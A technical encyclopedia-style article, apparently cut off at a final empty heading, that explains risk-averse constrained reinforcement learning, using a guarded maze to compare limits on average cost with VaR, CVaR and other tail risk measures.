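# Risk-averse constrained reinforcement learning: limiting rare, severe constraint violations in random environments

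## Constrained reinforcement learning and what a limit on average cost allows

Risk-averse constrained reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot or a building's energy controller, to earn reward while keeping its rarest and most severe safety failures within a set limit. It grew out of constrained reinforcement learning, which limits the average amount of harm. An average doesn't show how the harm is spread. A delivery robot that scrapes a wall lightly on every trip can have the same average as one that crashes badly on one trip in a hundred. Risk-averse methods apply the limit to the worst trips instead, which changes only one line of the standard problem.

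### Reward, cost and the constrained Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment (such as its position in a building), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of this loop. It assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose an action from what it observes. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as reaching a goal or running out of time. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average total reward per episode. Researchers usually discount that total by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99,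 a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives both a reward and a cost at each step. In many test environments, the cost is 1 when the agent does something unsafe, such as touching an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but would have to guess the right penalty before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent accepts collisions in order to move faster, and if it is too large, the agent learns to stand still. According to *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed in 2019 to make the separation of reward and cost the main formalism for safe exploration, and this separation eases the problem of capturing the whole trade-off in one reward function. The designer sets a limit on the cost, and the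 training procedure finds how much weight to give cost relative to reward.

The resulting model is the constrained Markov decision process, for which Altman's 1999 book is the usual reference. Write C for the episode cost, the discounted sum of the costs in one episode: C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … The problem is then to

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] over all policies, subject to E[C] ≤ d.

The inequality E[C] ≤ d limits the average cost. E stands for the expected value, which is the average over a very large number of episodes, and d is the cost limit. When costs are 0 or 1, d is a number of unsafe events. Yang and colleagues point out that a designer can set d below 1 to keep the agent away from harmful situations, or above 1 to tolerate several unsafe events per episode. An unsafe event differs from a violation, which is an episode whose total cost exceeds d. With d = 10 and no discounting,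 an episode with eleven collisions is a violation, but one with nine is not.

E[C] averages C over the starting state, the randomness of the environment, and any randomness in the policy. C therefore has a distribution of possible values, and the constraint limits only the mean. No single episode can violate such a limit, however bad it is. Oh's university lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show two distributions of episode cost that both have mean d, though one is wider and extends further into the region labeled as failure. Because their means are equal, any limit on average cost that allows one also allows the other.

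Discounting applies to the cost as well as the reward. It is harder to justify for the cost, because a collision late in an episode then counts less than the same collision near the start. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) set γ = 1 when they limited the probability of a failure in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, arguing that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

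### The Lagrange multiplier and the actor-critic scheme

Constrained reinforcement learning involves both reward and cost, and the two are usually combined into a single objective with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. Training maximises reward minus λ times cost, so for any fixed λ this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. λ is then adjusted during training. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026), the training program periodically runs some episodes, measures how far they exceed the limit, and adds a small multiple of that excess to λ, never letting λ fall below zero. For a limit d on average cost, the excess is the average cost minus d. While the average cost is above d, λ rises and costly actions are penalised more heavily; while it is below d, λ falls. If λ falls to zero and stays there, the limit has made no difference to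 what the agent does.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Paternain and colleagues that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap under mild assumptions, so in theory the best reward obtainable with a well-chosen multiplier on the cost equals the best reward obtainable under the constraint. The usual condition is that at least one policy keeps its average cost strictly below d. In practice, training can be unstable, and Oh lists oscillation of the multiplier as a cause. Trust-region methods avoid the changing multiplier by taking small policy steps and checking an approximation of the constraint at each one. Still, Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that simple multiplier methods have matched or beaten more elaborate ones in earlier benchmark comparisons, and most of the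 risk-averse algorithms build on them.

Most of these algorithms also share an actor-critic design. The actor is the policy, usually a neural network. A critic is a second learned function that predicts how much reward or cost will follow an action taken in a given state. Constrained algorithms use one kind of critic for reward and another for cost, and training shifts the actor towards actions for which predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost is high. The critics learn by moving each prediction towards the reward or cost the agent has just received plus the discounted prediction for the next step. Yang and colleagues describe a widely used method of this type, SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a cost critic and a multiplier to soft actor-critic. Soft actor-critic also rewards the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random, so that it continues to explore. The cost critic in SAC-Lagrangian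 predicts mean cost, so the method enforces a limit on average cost.

### The guarded maze

A small maze shows what such a method permits. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) introduced the maze for a problem without a separate cost. An agent has to reach a target, and the shortest path crosses a zone where a guard has a 20% chance of taking points from the agent's reward. The number of points taken is random and averages 32, so the agent loses 6.4 points per crossing on average. The short path still has a higher average reward than the long one, because the agent also loses a point for every extra step.

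McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, moved the guard's toll out of the reward and into the cost. Their agent starts at a random place in the lower left quarter of the maze and observes only its own coordinates. It loses one point of reward per step for the first 32 steps and gains 16 on reaching the goal; an episode that has not reached the goal after 100 steps ends there. One extra point waits in the upper right corner, which McCarthy and colleagues added as an incentive to explore the long route. The costs are as follows:

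- On the short route the agent pays a cost of 2 if there is no guard and 20 if there is one. The simulator decides at the start of each episode, with probability p, whether the guard is present, and the agent cannot see the result.
- On the long route the agent always pays a cost of 4. It earns less reward, because the route takes more steps.

The cost limit is d = 5. Discounting has little effect here because McCarthy and colleagues use γ = 0.9999, so even a cost on the hundredth step keeps about 99% of its value.

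The expected cost of the short route is 2(1 − p) + 20p, or 2 + 18p. McCarthy and colleagues ran the maze with p = 0.10 and p = 0.15, which gives averages of 3.8 and 4.7. The short route therefore satisfies the average limit of 5 in both settings, even though 10% or 15% of its episodes cost 20, four times the limit. It also earns more reward, so it is the correct solution to the standard problem, and their SAC-Lagrangian agent settled on it in every training run. Because the route's average cost is below the limit, the correct value of the multiplier is zero, and an agent trained without the cost would choose the same route.

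McCarthy and colleagues write that the short route "in the average case incurs less cost" than the long one. If this refers to the mean, it is true at p = 0.10, where the short route's mean is 3.8 and the long route's is 4, but false at p = 0.15, where the short route's mean is 4.7. The means are equal at p = 1/9, where 2 + 18p = 4. If "the average case" instead means the typical episode, which has no guard, the statement is true at both settings. The slip is small, but which route has the lower mean turns out to matter.

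In the maze, a lower limit would work at p = 0.15. Any d from 4 up to just under 4.7 excludes a policy that always takes the short route and still allows the long route, although the designer would have to know p fairly well to choose such a d. At p = 0.10, no value of d works, so a designer who wants the long route has to limit something other than the mean. The short route has the lower mean, so any limit on the mean strict enough to exclude it also excludes the long route. The only policies left are those that often avoid both tolls and so often fail to reach the goal.

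A limit on average cost gives some protection against large costs. If a policy's cost is never negative and has a mean of at most d, then by Markov's inequality at most one episode in k has a cost of k times d or more. With d = 5, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 20 or more, and at most one in a hundred can cost 500 or more. Doubling the severity only halves the permitted frequency. If a cost of 20 means a ruined machine, a guarantee of no more than one ruined machine in four episodes is close to worthless. Lowering that to one in a hundred would require a limit of 0.2, far below what either route in the maze can achieve.

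### Mixing

Suppose now that the guard is present with probability 0.20, as in Greenberg and colleagues' original maze. The short route then has an average cost of 5.6, which exceeds the limit of 5. The agent can still take it in some episodes, because the long route costs only 4. If it takes the short route in a fraction q of episodes and the long route in the rest, its average cost is 5.6q + 4(1 − q), which equals 5 when q = 0.625. The agent can therefore take the short route in 62.5% of episodes and satisfy the constraint. It meets a guard in a fifth of those episodes, so one episode in eight costs 20. Since the short route earns more reward, this mixture is a better solution to the standard problem than always taking the long route.

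| Policy | Guard probability | Average cost | Episodes costing 20 | Meets the average limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0.10 | 3.8 | 10% | yes |
| Always short | 0.15 | 4.7 | 15% | yes |
| Always short | 0.20 | 5.6 | 20% | no |
| Short in 62.5% of episodes, otherwise long | 0.20 | 5.0 | 12.5% | yes |
| Always long | any | 4.0 | none | yes |

Adjusting the multiplier λ leads to the same fraction indirectly. Suppose the short route earns Δ more reward than the long one. Its average cost is also 1.6 higher, so it remains the better choice after the penalty as long as λ is below Δ/1.6. In that range, an agent that responds at once takes the short route, its average cost is 0.6 over the limit, and λ rises. When λ is above Δ/1.6, the agent takes the long route, its average cost is 1 under the limit, and λ falls. These changes cancel over time only if the agent takes the short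 route in 62.5% of the updates. When λ equals Δ/1.6, the two routes are equally good, so λ alone does not determine how often the agent should take each. This is a simple case of the oscillation Oh warns about, and a practitioner who stops training at an arbitrary moment may end up with either route.

Other problems with a limit on average cost can also require a mixture of policies. Suppose each policy that involves no randomness is a point on a plot, with average cost on one axis and average reward on the other. Choosing between two policies by a coin toss gives a point on the straight line between them. The average limit is a vertical line at d, and when the most rewarding policy lies beyond it, the best permitted point is where that line crosses the segment between a policy that exceeds the limit and one that keeps it. With more limits, the mixture may need more policies. A theorem in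 *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) establishes, under its conditions, that a problem with N average limits has an optimal policy that mixes N + 1 stationary ones, meaning policies that stay the same over time. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) gives a sharper count for long-run average costs, in which only the limits that bind add to the number. The maze fits this pattern, since one route suffices at p = 0.10 and 0.15, where the limit does not bind, and the optimum needs both routes at 0.20, where it does.

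Moghimi and Ávila Pires's main complaint about the standard framework is that it allows optimal solutions that combine infrequent catastrophic behaviour with frequent, overly cautious behaviour. The maze is a mild example, because the long route at least reaches the goal. In a starker example, an agent can either stand still, with no cost and no reward, or rush to the goal at a cost of 100. With d = 5, the optimal policy rushes in one episode out of twenty and stands still in the other nineteen, which is probably not what anyone who set a limit of 5 intended. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also found high-cost episodes in a simulated driving task, where a trained agent with an average limit kept its mean cost just under the budget while some episodes cost more than twice as much.

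An average limit may also allow violations that are small but very common. Yang and colleagues give an example with two steps. At each step the agent can move, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, which brings neither. The limit on average cost is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice and exceeds 1.95. Raising the probability until the average cost is exactly 1.95 would increase this share to about 95%. Yang and colleagues consider such a policy hardly acceptable for safety-critical problems, and they are right if 1.95 marks a real physical threshold. But each violation exceeds the limit by only 0.05, so the example shows how frequent violations can be, and the guarded maze is better evidence of how severe they can be.

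The problem remains even if the agent is not allowed to randomize its actions. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that has to cross a cave through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A promises more reward but has a one-half probability of containing rocks, which damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5. The rover's sensor is correct 80% of the time, so the expected cost of entering tunnel A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it reports clear ground. These average to 5 over the sensor's random reports, so a rover that always enters tunnel A meets the limit. Ho and colleagues show that this policy is optimal in a simplified version of the problem, where its reward is 12, compared with 10 for choosing tunnel B at the outset. In half of all runs, the rover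 therefore enters tunnel A after a warning of rocks, even though tunnel B is clear. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction" and attribute it to the formulation of the problem, so a better algorithm for the same formulation would reproduce it more faithfully.

How serious this problem is depends on what the cost measures. Ho and colleagues mention energy budgets among the uses of constrained models. Over a fleet or a year, a trip that uses too much energy does no harm if other trips use less, so the operator cares about the average, and mixing is a sensible use of the allowance. Broken wheels are different, because a rover that keeps its wheels does not make up for one that lost them. The case for a limit on the tail rests on costs of this second kind.

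### What the risk-averse version aims at

McCarthy and colleagues state the aim of risk-averse constrained reinforcement learning in words: to learn policies that "minimise the likelihood of rare and catastrophic constraint violations" caused by the environment's randomness. The problem that they then write down is

maximise expected reward over all policies, subject to T(C) ≤ d,

where T is a measure of the worst part of the distribution of C. Their choice for T is conditional value-at-risk, the mean cost over the worst share α of episodes, with α = 0.05 in the maze. For the short route at p = 0.10 the worst 5% of episodes all cost 20, so T(C) is 20 and the route is out. For the long route T(C) is 4. The limit is the same number as before, and the reward is the same; only the summary of the cost has changed, from E to T.

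The formal problem differs from the verbal aim, though, because it does not minimise the likelihood or size of a violation. The agent maximises only reward, subject to a limit on the tail measure. Suppose the maze had a third route, one step longer than the long one, with no cost. A designer who wanted to minimise harm might well choose it. The formal problem still selects the long route, because tails of 4 and 0 both satisfy the limit of 5 and the long route is one step shorter. More generally, where more risk brings more reward, an optimal policy takes as much risk as the limit allows. If the measure T tolerates some violations, an optimal policy will include them whenever they increase reward.

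Besides limits on conditional value-at-risk, Chow and colleagues study a chance constraint, which requires the probability of a cost at or above a threshold to stay below a chosen level. This is closer to the stated aim of minimising the likelihood of a violation, but it only caps that likelihood. To minimise it, one would have to make the probability of a violation the objective and impose a minimum on reward. The stated aim is therefore best read as a motive. An algorithm in this field, if it works, keeps a tail measure below d, and the protection is only as good as the choice of measure, risk level and limit.

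Research on limits of this kind predates the term "risk-averse constrained reinforcement learning". Kadota and colleagues allowed general utility functions of the total cost as constraints in 2006, and Xu and Mannor showed in 2011 how to solve chance-constrained problems by adding the reward accumulated so far to the state. In 2015, Chow and colleagues brought chance constraints and conditional value-at-risk limits to learning from samples. They named only a few earlier treatments of risk as a constraint, among them Chow and Pavone (2013) and Borkar and Jain (2014). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) also dates the first learning methods with such limits to 2014 and 2015. Yang and colleagues applied the idea to soft actor-critic in 2021, and in 2024 Kim and colleagues extended it to a broader class of tail measures and proved convergence for small problems.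 Two 2025 papers, by McCarthy and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, use the term in their titles for slightly different problems. McCarthy and colleagues limit the tail of the total cost of an episode, whereas Lee and colleagues apply the risk measure to the rewards of single steps, in both the objective and the constraints.

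## Measures of the worst outcomes

The measure T in the constraint T(C) ≤ d determines how often a policy may exceed the limit and whether the size of the excess matters. Most candidate measures come from finance and insurance, and the guarded maze is simple enough to calculate them by hand.

### Violation probability and value-at-risk

A chance constraint limits how often violations happen:

P(C > d) ≤ α.

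With α = 0.05, at most one episode in twenty may be a violation. Value-at-risk (VaR) puts the same idea on the scale of costs:

VaR_α(C) = the smallest number η for which P(C > η) ≤ α.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses the fact that VaR_α(C) ≤ d is equivalent to P(C > d) ≤ α. VaR_α(C) is the smallest η for which P(C > η) ≤ α, so if P(C > d) ≤ α, the VaR is at most d. Conversely, if the VaR is at most d, any cost above d is also above the VaR, and costs above the VaR have probability at most α.

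The short route has a cost of 2 without a guard and 20 with one. Its VaR at α = 0.05 is 2 when the guard probability p is at most 0.05, and jumps to 20 once p exceeds 0.05.

A VaR limit can also be written as a limit on an average. Let I be 1 if the episode's total cost exceeds d and 0 otherwise. The mean of I is the probability of a violation, so the limit becomes E[I] ≤ α, which has the standard form. But I depends on the cost of the whole episode, and when violations are rare it is 0 in almost every episode. Tangri and Calliess describe it as an extremely sparse signal, which makes learning from it inefficient.

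### Conditional value-at-risk

To approximate conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean cost over the worst share α of episodes, at α = 0.05, one can run 1,000 episodes, sort them by cost, and average the 50 most expensive. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that this average converges to the CVaR as the number of episodes grows. The exact formula averages the VaR over all levels from 0 to α:

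CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(C) du.

At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean. The same quantity also goes by the names expected shortfall, average value-at-risk and tail value-at-risk.

If p is below 0.05, the worst 5% of episodes on the short route include every episode with a guard, which is a share p, and enough ordinary episodes to make up the rest. The CVaR is therefore

[20p + 2(0.05 − p)] / 0.05 = 2 + 360p.

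At p = 0.01 it is 5.6. From p = 0.05 upwards it is 20.

McCarthy and colleagues define CVaR as the mean cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. This common formula is correct for continuous distributions but can be wrong in the maze, where it may include too many ordinary episodes. At p = 0.01 the VaR is 2, and every episode costs at least 2, so the formula averages over all episodes and gives 2.18 instead of 5.6. Taken literally, it would let the short route pass a limit of 5 up to p = 0.05, as VaR does. Acerbi and Tasche correct the formula by including only enough of the episodes that cost exactly the VaR to fill the share α. The correction doesn't change the CVaR in McCarthy and colleagues' maze, because both formulas give 20 at their guard probabilities of 0.10 and 0.15.

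Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a technique that finds the VaR and optimises the CVaR at the same time. It rests on a formula that needs no sorting:

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)⁺] / α },

where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. One can think of η as a trial threshold. Raising η by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and lowers the second at the rate P(C > η)/α. It pays to raise η while more than a share α of episodes lies above it, and to stop when that is no longer so, which happens at the VaR. On the short route with p = 0.01, any η between 2 and 20 gives η + 0.2(20 − η) = 4 + 0.8η. This is smallest at η = 2, where it equals 5.6, as before.

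For a fixed η, the expression in braces is an ordinary expected value plus a constant. A CVaR limit holds if at least one η makes the expression d or less, so a learning algorithm can adjust η alongside the policy. Lee and colleagues do this with the rewards of single steps.

CVaR is also the highest mean cost that can be produced by reassigning the probabilities of outcomes, provided that no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before (Föllmer and Weber, 2015, *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*). At α = 0.05 the factor is 20. On the short route, the most damaging reassignment raises the guard probability from p to 20p, and the mean becomes 2 + 18 × 20p, or 2 + 360p again. A CVaR limit at this level therefore requires the mean cost to stay within the limit even if guards are twenty times as common as the designer believed.

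### How many guards each limit tolerates

With d = 5 and α = 0.05, the average limit allows an agent to take the short route every time only if 2 + 18p ≤ 5, so the guard probability p can be as high as one in six. The CVaR limit requires 2 + 360p ≤ 5, so p can be at most one in 120. The last column repeats the calculation for a guard who costs 200 instead of 20.

| Limit of 5 on | Largest p if a guard costs 20 | Largest p if a guard costs 200 |
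|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 16.7% | 1.5% |
| VaR, α = 0.05 | 5% | 5% |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0.83% | 0.08% |

Multiplying the guard's cost by ten divides the other two tolerances by eleven but leaves the VaR tolerance unchanged. VaR ignores severity, so exceeding the limit by 195 counts the same as exceeding it by 15.

With the higher-cost guard, the VaR limit is looser than the average limit. At p = 0.05 the short route has a mean cost of 11.9, more than twice d, and still satisfies the VaR limit. The two tolerances are equal when the guard's cost is 62, and above that the average limit is stricter. Replacing an average limit with a VaR limit at the same d may therefore reduce protection. This cannot happen with CVaR, because the mean of the worst episodes is never below the mean of all episodes.

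### From CVaR to VaR, but not back

If CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, the probability of a violation is at most α. Suppose instead that it were greater than α. Then the worst share α of episodes would all be violations, each with C > d, so their mean C would exceed d, which contradicts the assumption. Rockafellar and Uryasev likewise note that portfolios with a low CVaR necessarily have a low VaR.

The converse is not true. On the short route with p = 0.03, only 3% of episodes violate the constraint, so the route meets the VaR limit, but its CVaR is 12.8.

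If costs are never negative, a CVaR limit of d also restricts how often large violations occur. If a share q of episodes, no larger than α, have costs of at least kd, those episodes alone contribute at least qkd/α to the CVaR, so q can be at most α/k. With d = 5 and α = 0.05, at most 1.25% of episodes can have a cost of 20 or more, whereas the limit on average cost allowed up to 25%.

Any policy that meets a CVaR limit at α = 0.05 also meets the VaR condition of staying within d in at least 95% of episodes, but many policies that meet the VaR condition do not meet the CVaR limit. McCarthy and colleagues give their maze agents this CVaR limit but describe them as "trained to satisfy the threshold of 5 in 95% of the episodes", a common description that matches the VaR condition instead. For guard probabilities between 0.83% and 5%, an agent under the VaR condition would take the short route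 and an agent under the CVaR limit would not. At the guard probabilities they tested, both conditions exclude a policy that always takes the short route.

A more serious confusion is that α has two meanings. Some papers use it for the share of worst outcomes, so caution means a small α, while others use it for the confidence level, which is one minus that share, so caution means an α near 1. The thesis-style survey *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) writes CVaR with the subscript 0.95 for the worst 5%. The meanings of other letters also vary. For example, β is the tail share in Lee and colleagues' paper and the confidence level in *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021).

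McCarthy and colleagues use α in both senses. Their first definition of CVaR covers the worst share α, but their later formulas average the costs from the α-quantile upwards and divide by 1 − α. With α = 0.05, the later formulas discard only the 5% of episodes with the lowest costs and average the other 95%. The short route's CVaR is then about 3.9 at p = 0.10 and 4.8 at p = 0.15, both below the limit of 5. An agent trained with that measure should have taken the short route, but most of the agents trained with their method settled on the long one, so their experiments almost certainly used the worst 5%. Anyone who copied the later formulas with α = 0.05 would get a constraint barely stricter than a limit on the average cost.

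### Other measures

The **expected excess over the limit**, E[(C − d)⁺], is the average amount by which episodes exceed d, counting episodes within the limit as zero. Föllmer and Weber trace it to the actuary Hattendorf, who introduced it in 1868 as "mean risk". On the short route it is 15p, or 195p with the more expensive guard, so it depends on both how often violations occur and how severe they are. It needs a separate limit, because d is already part of the formula. If a designer allows an average excess of 0.15, the short route is acceptable up to p = 0.01. Setting η = d in the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev shows that this limit also keeps the CVaR at or below 5 + 0.15/0.05 = 8.

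**Spectral risk measures.** CVaR gives equal weight to every outcome in the worst share α and none to the rest. A spectral risk measure lets the weight vary:

∫₀¹ q(u) σ(u) du,

where q(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. The weights σ(u) are never negative, never decrease as the cost rises, and integrate to 1. CVaR is the case where σ jumps from 0 to 1/α at u = 1 − α. VaR is not in this family, because it puts all its weight on one point and none on anything worse. Moghimi and Ku (2026), in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, list several weightings for rewards, including exponential and power functions and a mixture of mean and CVaR. Applied to cost, an equal mixture with α = 0.05 gives the short route a value of 2 + 189p, and a limit of 5 then tolerates guards up to about 1.6%.

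**Optimized certainty equivalents.** These generalise the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev in a different direction:

min over t of { t + E[g(C − t)] }.

Föllmer and Weber explain the original version, for income, as the best split between a certain amount available now and an uncertain remainder. For costs, one can imagine accepting a certain cost t in advance and applying the function g to the remainder. CVaR results when g(x) is (x)⁺/α, which multiplies any cost above t by 1/α and subtracts nothing when the cost falls below t. Lee and colleagues state their results for this whole class, although they write out the CVaR case.

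**The entropic measure.** If g(x) is (e^{βx} − 1)/β, the best t can be found by calculus, and the result is

(1/β) log E[e^{βC}], with β > 0.

As β approaches 0 this becomes the mean, and as β grows it approaches the worst case. Because the cost is in an exponent, severity soon outweighs probability. With β = 0.1 and d = 5, the short route is acceptable up to p = 6.9% if a guard costs 20. If a guard costs 200, that limit falls to less than one in a billion. β also depends on the unit of cost, so a designer who switches from euros to cents has to divide β by 100 to keep the same constraint.

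The strictest measure is the **worst case**, the smallest number that C exceeds with probability zero. A worst-case limit of 5 excludes the short route for every p above 0, even one in a trillion. This measure suits harms that must never happen and that some available policy can rule out. In many physical environments no policy can do that, so the constraint can't be satisfied.

### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For costs they are:

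- *Monotonicity*: if one policy costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its risk is at least as high.
- *Translation*: adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the risk.
- *Scaling*: doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- *Subadditivity*: the risk of a sum of two costs is at most the sum of their risks.

| Measure | Coherent | Properties that fail |
|---|---|---|
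| Mean, CVaR, spectral measures, worst case | yes | none |
| VaR | no | subadditivity |
| Entropic measure | no | scaling, subadditivity |
| Optimized certainty equivalents | some, including CVaR | usually scaling and subadditivity |
| Expected excess over a positive d | no | translation, scaling, subadditivity |

Föllmer and Weber show why VaR fails using two events that are each rare enough for VaR to ignore, but whose combined probability is not. Suppose a robot has to pass two independent crossings like the one on the short route, each with a guard probability of 4%. At α = 0.05, each crossing has a VaR of 2. The chance of meeting at least one guard is 7.84%, so the VaR of the whole trip is 22, far above the sum of 4. The CVaR is 16.4 for each crossing and about 22.6 for the trip, which is below the sum of 32.8. An engineer can therefore divide a CVaR budget among the hazards on a trip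 and know that the total will hold, whereas with VaR the trip can break the limit even when every hazard meets its share.

The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is a popular risk measure, but it violates monotonicity. On the short route with p = 0.10, the cost has a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 5.4, so the mean plus four standard deviations is 25.4. A policy that costs 20 every time has no spread and scores 20. By this measure, an agent could reduce its risk by making its good episodes as bad as its worst ones. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* gives the related combination of mean and variance as an example of a measure that is not monotone.

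The scaling property is more open to dispute. Föllmer and Weber consider it questionable in finance because it implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable at any size. They prefer the wider class of convex measures, which includes the entropic one. Their objection is weaker here because a policy's costs don't usually grow the way an investor's losses can when they buy more of an asset. For a policy, scaling mostly means that changing the units of cost leaves the constraint unchanged, provided d is converted too.

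### The choice between VaR and CVaR

A rule that no more than one trip in twenty may exceed the limit is easy to state and understand, and an inspector can check it by counting. Tangri and Calliess argue for VaR limits on similar grounds, and mention a margin call (a broker's demand for more collateral) and the destruction of a robot's components. In such cases the event itself is the harm, and how far the cost exceeded the threshold may matter little.

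A common objection to limiting only the probability that cost exceeds a threshold d is that this can miss considerable risks above the threshold, as Föllmer and Weber point out. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, because once an episode's cost has exceeded d, further cost in that episode doesn't change the probability of a violation. A driving agent that has already exceeded its collision limit can then drive recklessly if doing so earns more reward. Under a CVaR limit, further costs in the worst episodes still count in full.

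CVaR is also easier to optimise, at least in finance. According to the talk abstract *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, VaR calculated from scenarios is neither convex nor smooth and has several local extrema, where an optimiser can get stuck. CVaR is convex in the losses, and linear programming can handle large portfolio problems with it. Little of this applies to a neural-network policy, because the cost is far from convex in the policy's parameters. The more useful advantage in reinforcement learning is that (C − η)⁺ grows with the size of the excess, while the violation signal I is always 0 or 1. Tangri and Calliess object that CVaR estimates are unstable when α is very small, and they instead enforce their VaR limit through a bound based on the mean and variance.

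Another argument for VaR is its statistical robustness. A small change in the distribution of costs, such as a few extreme episodes, can change CVaR a lot but usually barely affects VaR. Föllmer and Weber report that Kou and Peng (2014) proposed returning to VaR for this reason. They also describe a newer definition of robustness that takes the tail into account, under which CVaR is as robust as a convex measure can be. For a safety constraint, insensitivity to the tail seems a doubtful advantage, since the constraint is supposed to catch those few extreme episodes.

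A stronger objection to CVaR is that it combines frequency and severity in a single number. The short route has a CVaR of 5.6 when 1% of episodes have a cost of 20, and also when 0.1% have a cost of 182. An operator with one spare robot may view these two cases very differently. Reporting the violation probability beside the CVaR distinguishes them, but a CVaR limit can still be too cautious. If only the frequency of violations matters, the limit unnecessarily rules out the short route in the maze when the guard probability is between 0.83% and 5%, and the agent loses that route's reward. Föllmer and Weber note that, among convex risk measures that depend only on the distribution, CVaR is the smallest that is never below VaR. Any less cautious measure of this kind would therefore fall below VaR in some cases.

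The choice therefore depends mainly on whether harm keeps growing beyond d. If it doesn't, as may be the case for a margin call, limiting the probability of violation is enough. The case for CVaR is much stronger for collisions and repair bills, where harm does keep growing, provided that the designer has given severe events a realistic cost. If the simulator records every crash as a cost of 1, a scratched bumper and a wrecked machine count the same in CVaR.

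## Where the randomness comes from

A tail limit depends on how the episode cost C varies, regardless of the cause. McCarthy and colleagues attribute the violations they want to prevent to an environment's "inherent randomness", while Yang and colleagues also count the agent's own random policy as a source. The source matters in practice because an agent can stop choosing actions at random and can avoid a guarded corridor, but it can't prevent a power cut.

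### Sources of variation in episode cost

*STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) classifies the randomness in an agent's environment. Its types include noise in how actions are carried out, random events that the agent doesn't influence, changes in the environment's rules over time, and information missing from the agent's observations. Randomness in an episode's cost also comes from random costs, random starting conditions and the policy itself.

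| Source | Example | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | A robot slips and moves sideways | Keep away from places where a slip does harm |
| Random costs | The same crossing has a different toll each time | Avoid the crossing, if there is another way |
| Random start or layout | Hazards appear in new places each episode | Adapt its path, but not choose where it starts |
| Hidden facts | A guard whom the agent cannot see | Avoid the place, or look first if it has a sensor |
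| Outside events | A power cut | Only reduce the damage, for example with a charged battery |
| The policy's own choices | A coin toss between two routes | Stop randomizing |

Random costs and random transitions are mathematically interchangeable. In Yang and colleagues' model, the cost is a fixed function of the state and action, so the model has to represent a random cost as a random move to one of several states with different costs.

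Random layouts can make a tail limit impossible to satisfy. Suppose that in 5% of layouts the agent starts among hazards and incurs a cost of at least 6 whatever it does. Then the CVaR at α = 0.05 is at least 6 for every policy, so no policy can satisfy a limit of 5. A limit of 5 on the average cost may still be easy to meet, because lower costs in the other 95% of episodes can offset the bad starts.

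The agent has even less control when the randomness comes from outside events. In McCarthy and colleagues' building-energy experiment, the policy affects the cost of an outage but not how often the power fails. A tail limit is useful there only if preparing for outages can bring the cost of the worst months below d.

Whether the guard is present is already settled when the episode begins but hidden from the agent, so a sensor could in principle remove the uncertainty. An agent that could see the guard in time would take the short route at a cost of 2 when he is absent and the long route at a cost of 4 when he is present. Its cost would never exceed 4, and it would satisfy every limit in the maze at any guard probability. Barsainyan and colleagues split the variance of an outcome into a part that remains when the true state is known and a part due to not knowing the state. On the short route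 at p = 0.10, the variance of the cost is 29.2, all of it due to not knowing whether the guard is present. A tail limit makes an agent without a sensor give up the short route, which it could take in nine episodes out of ten if it had one.

Hidden facts also affect the tail more than their average cost suggests, because they last for the whole episode. For example, suppose a patrol robot makes the guarded crossing ten times per episode, with p = 0.10. Its average cost per episode is 38 whether the guard's state is drawn once per episode or separately at each crossing. With a single draw, a tenth of episodes cost 200, so the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 200. With separate draws, high and low crossing costs mostly average out within an episode, and the CVaR is about 79.

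### When the environment is deterministic

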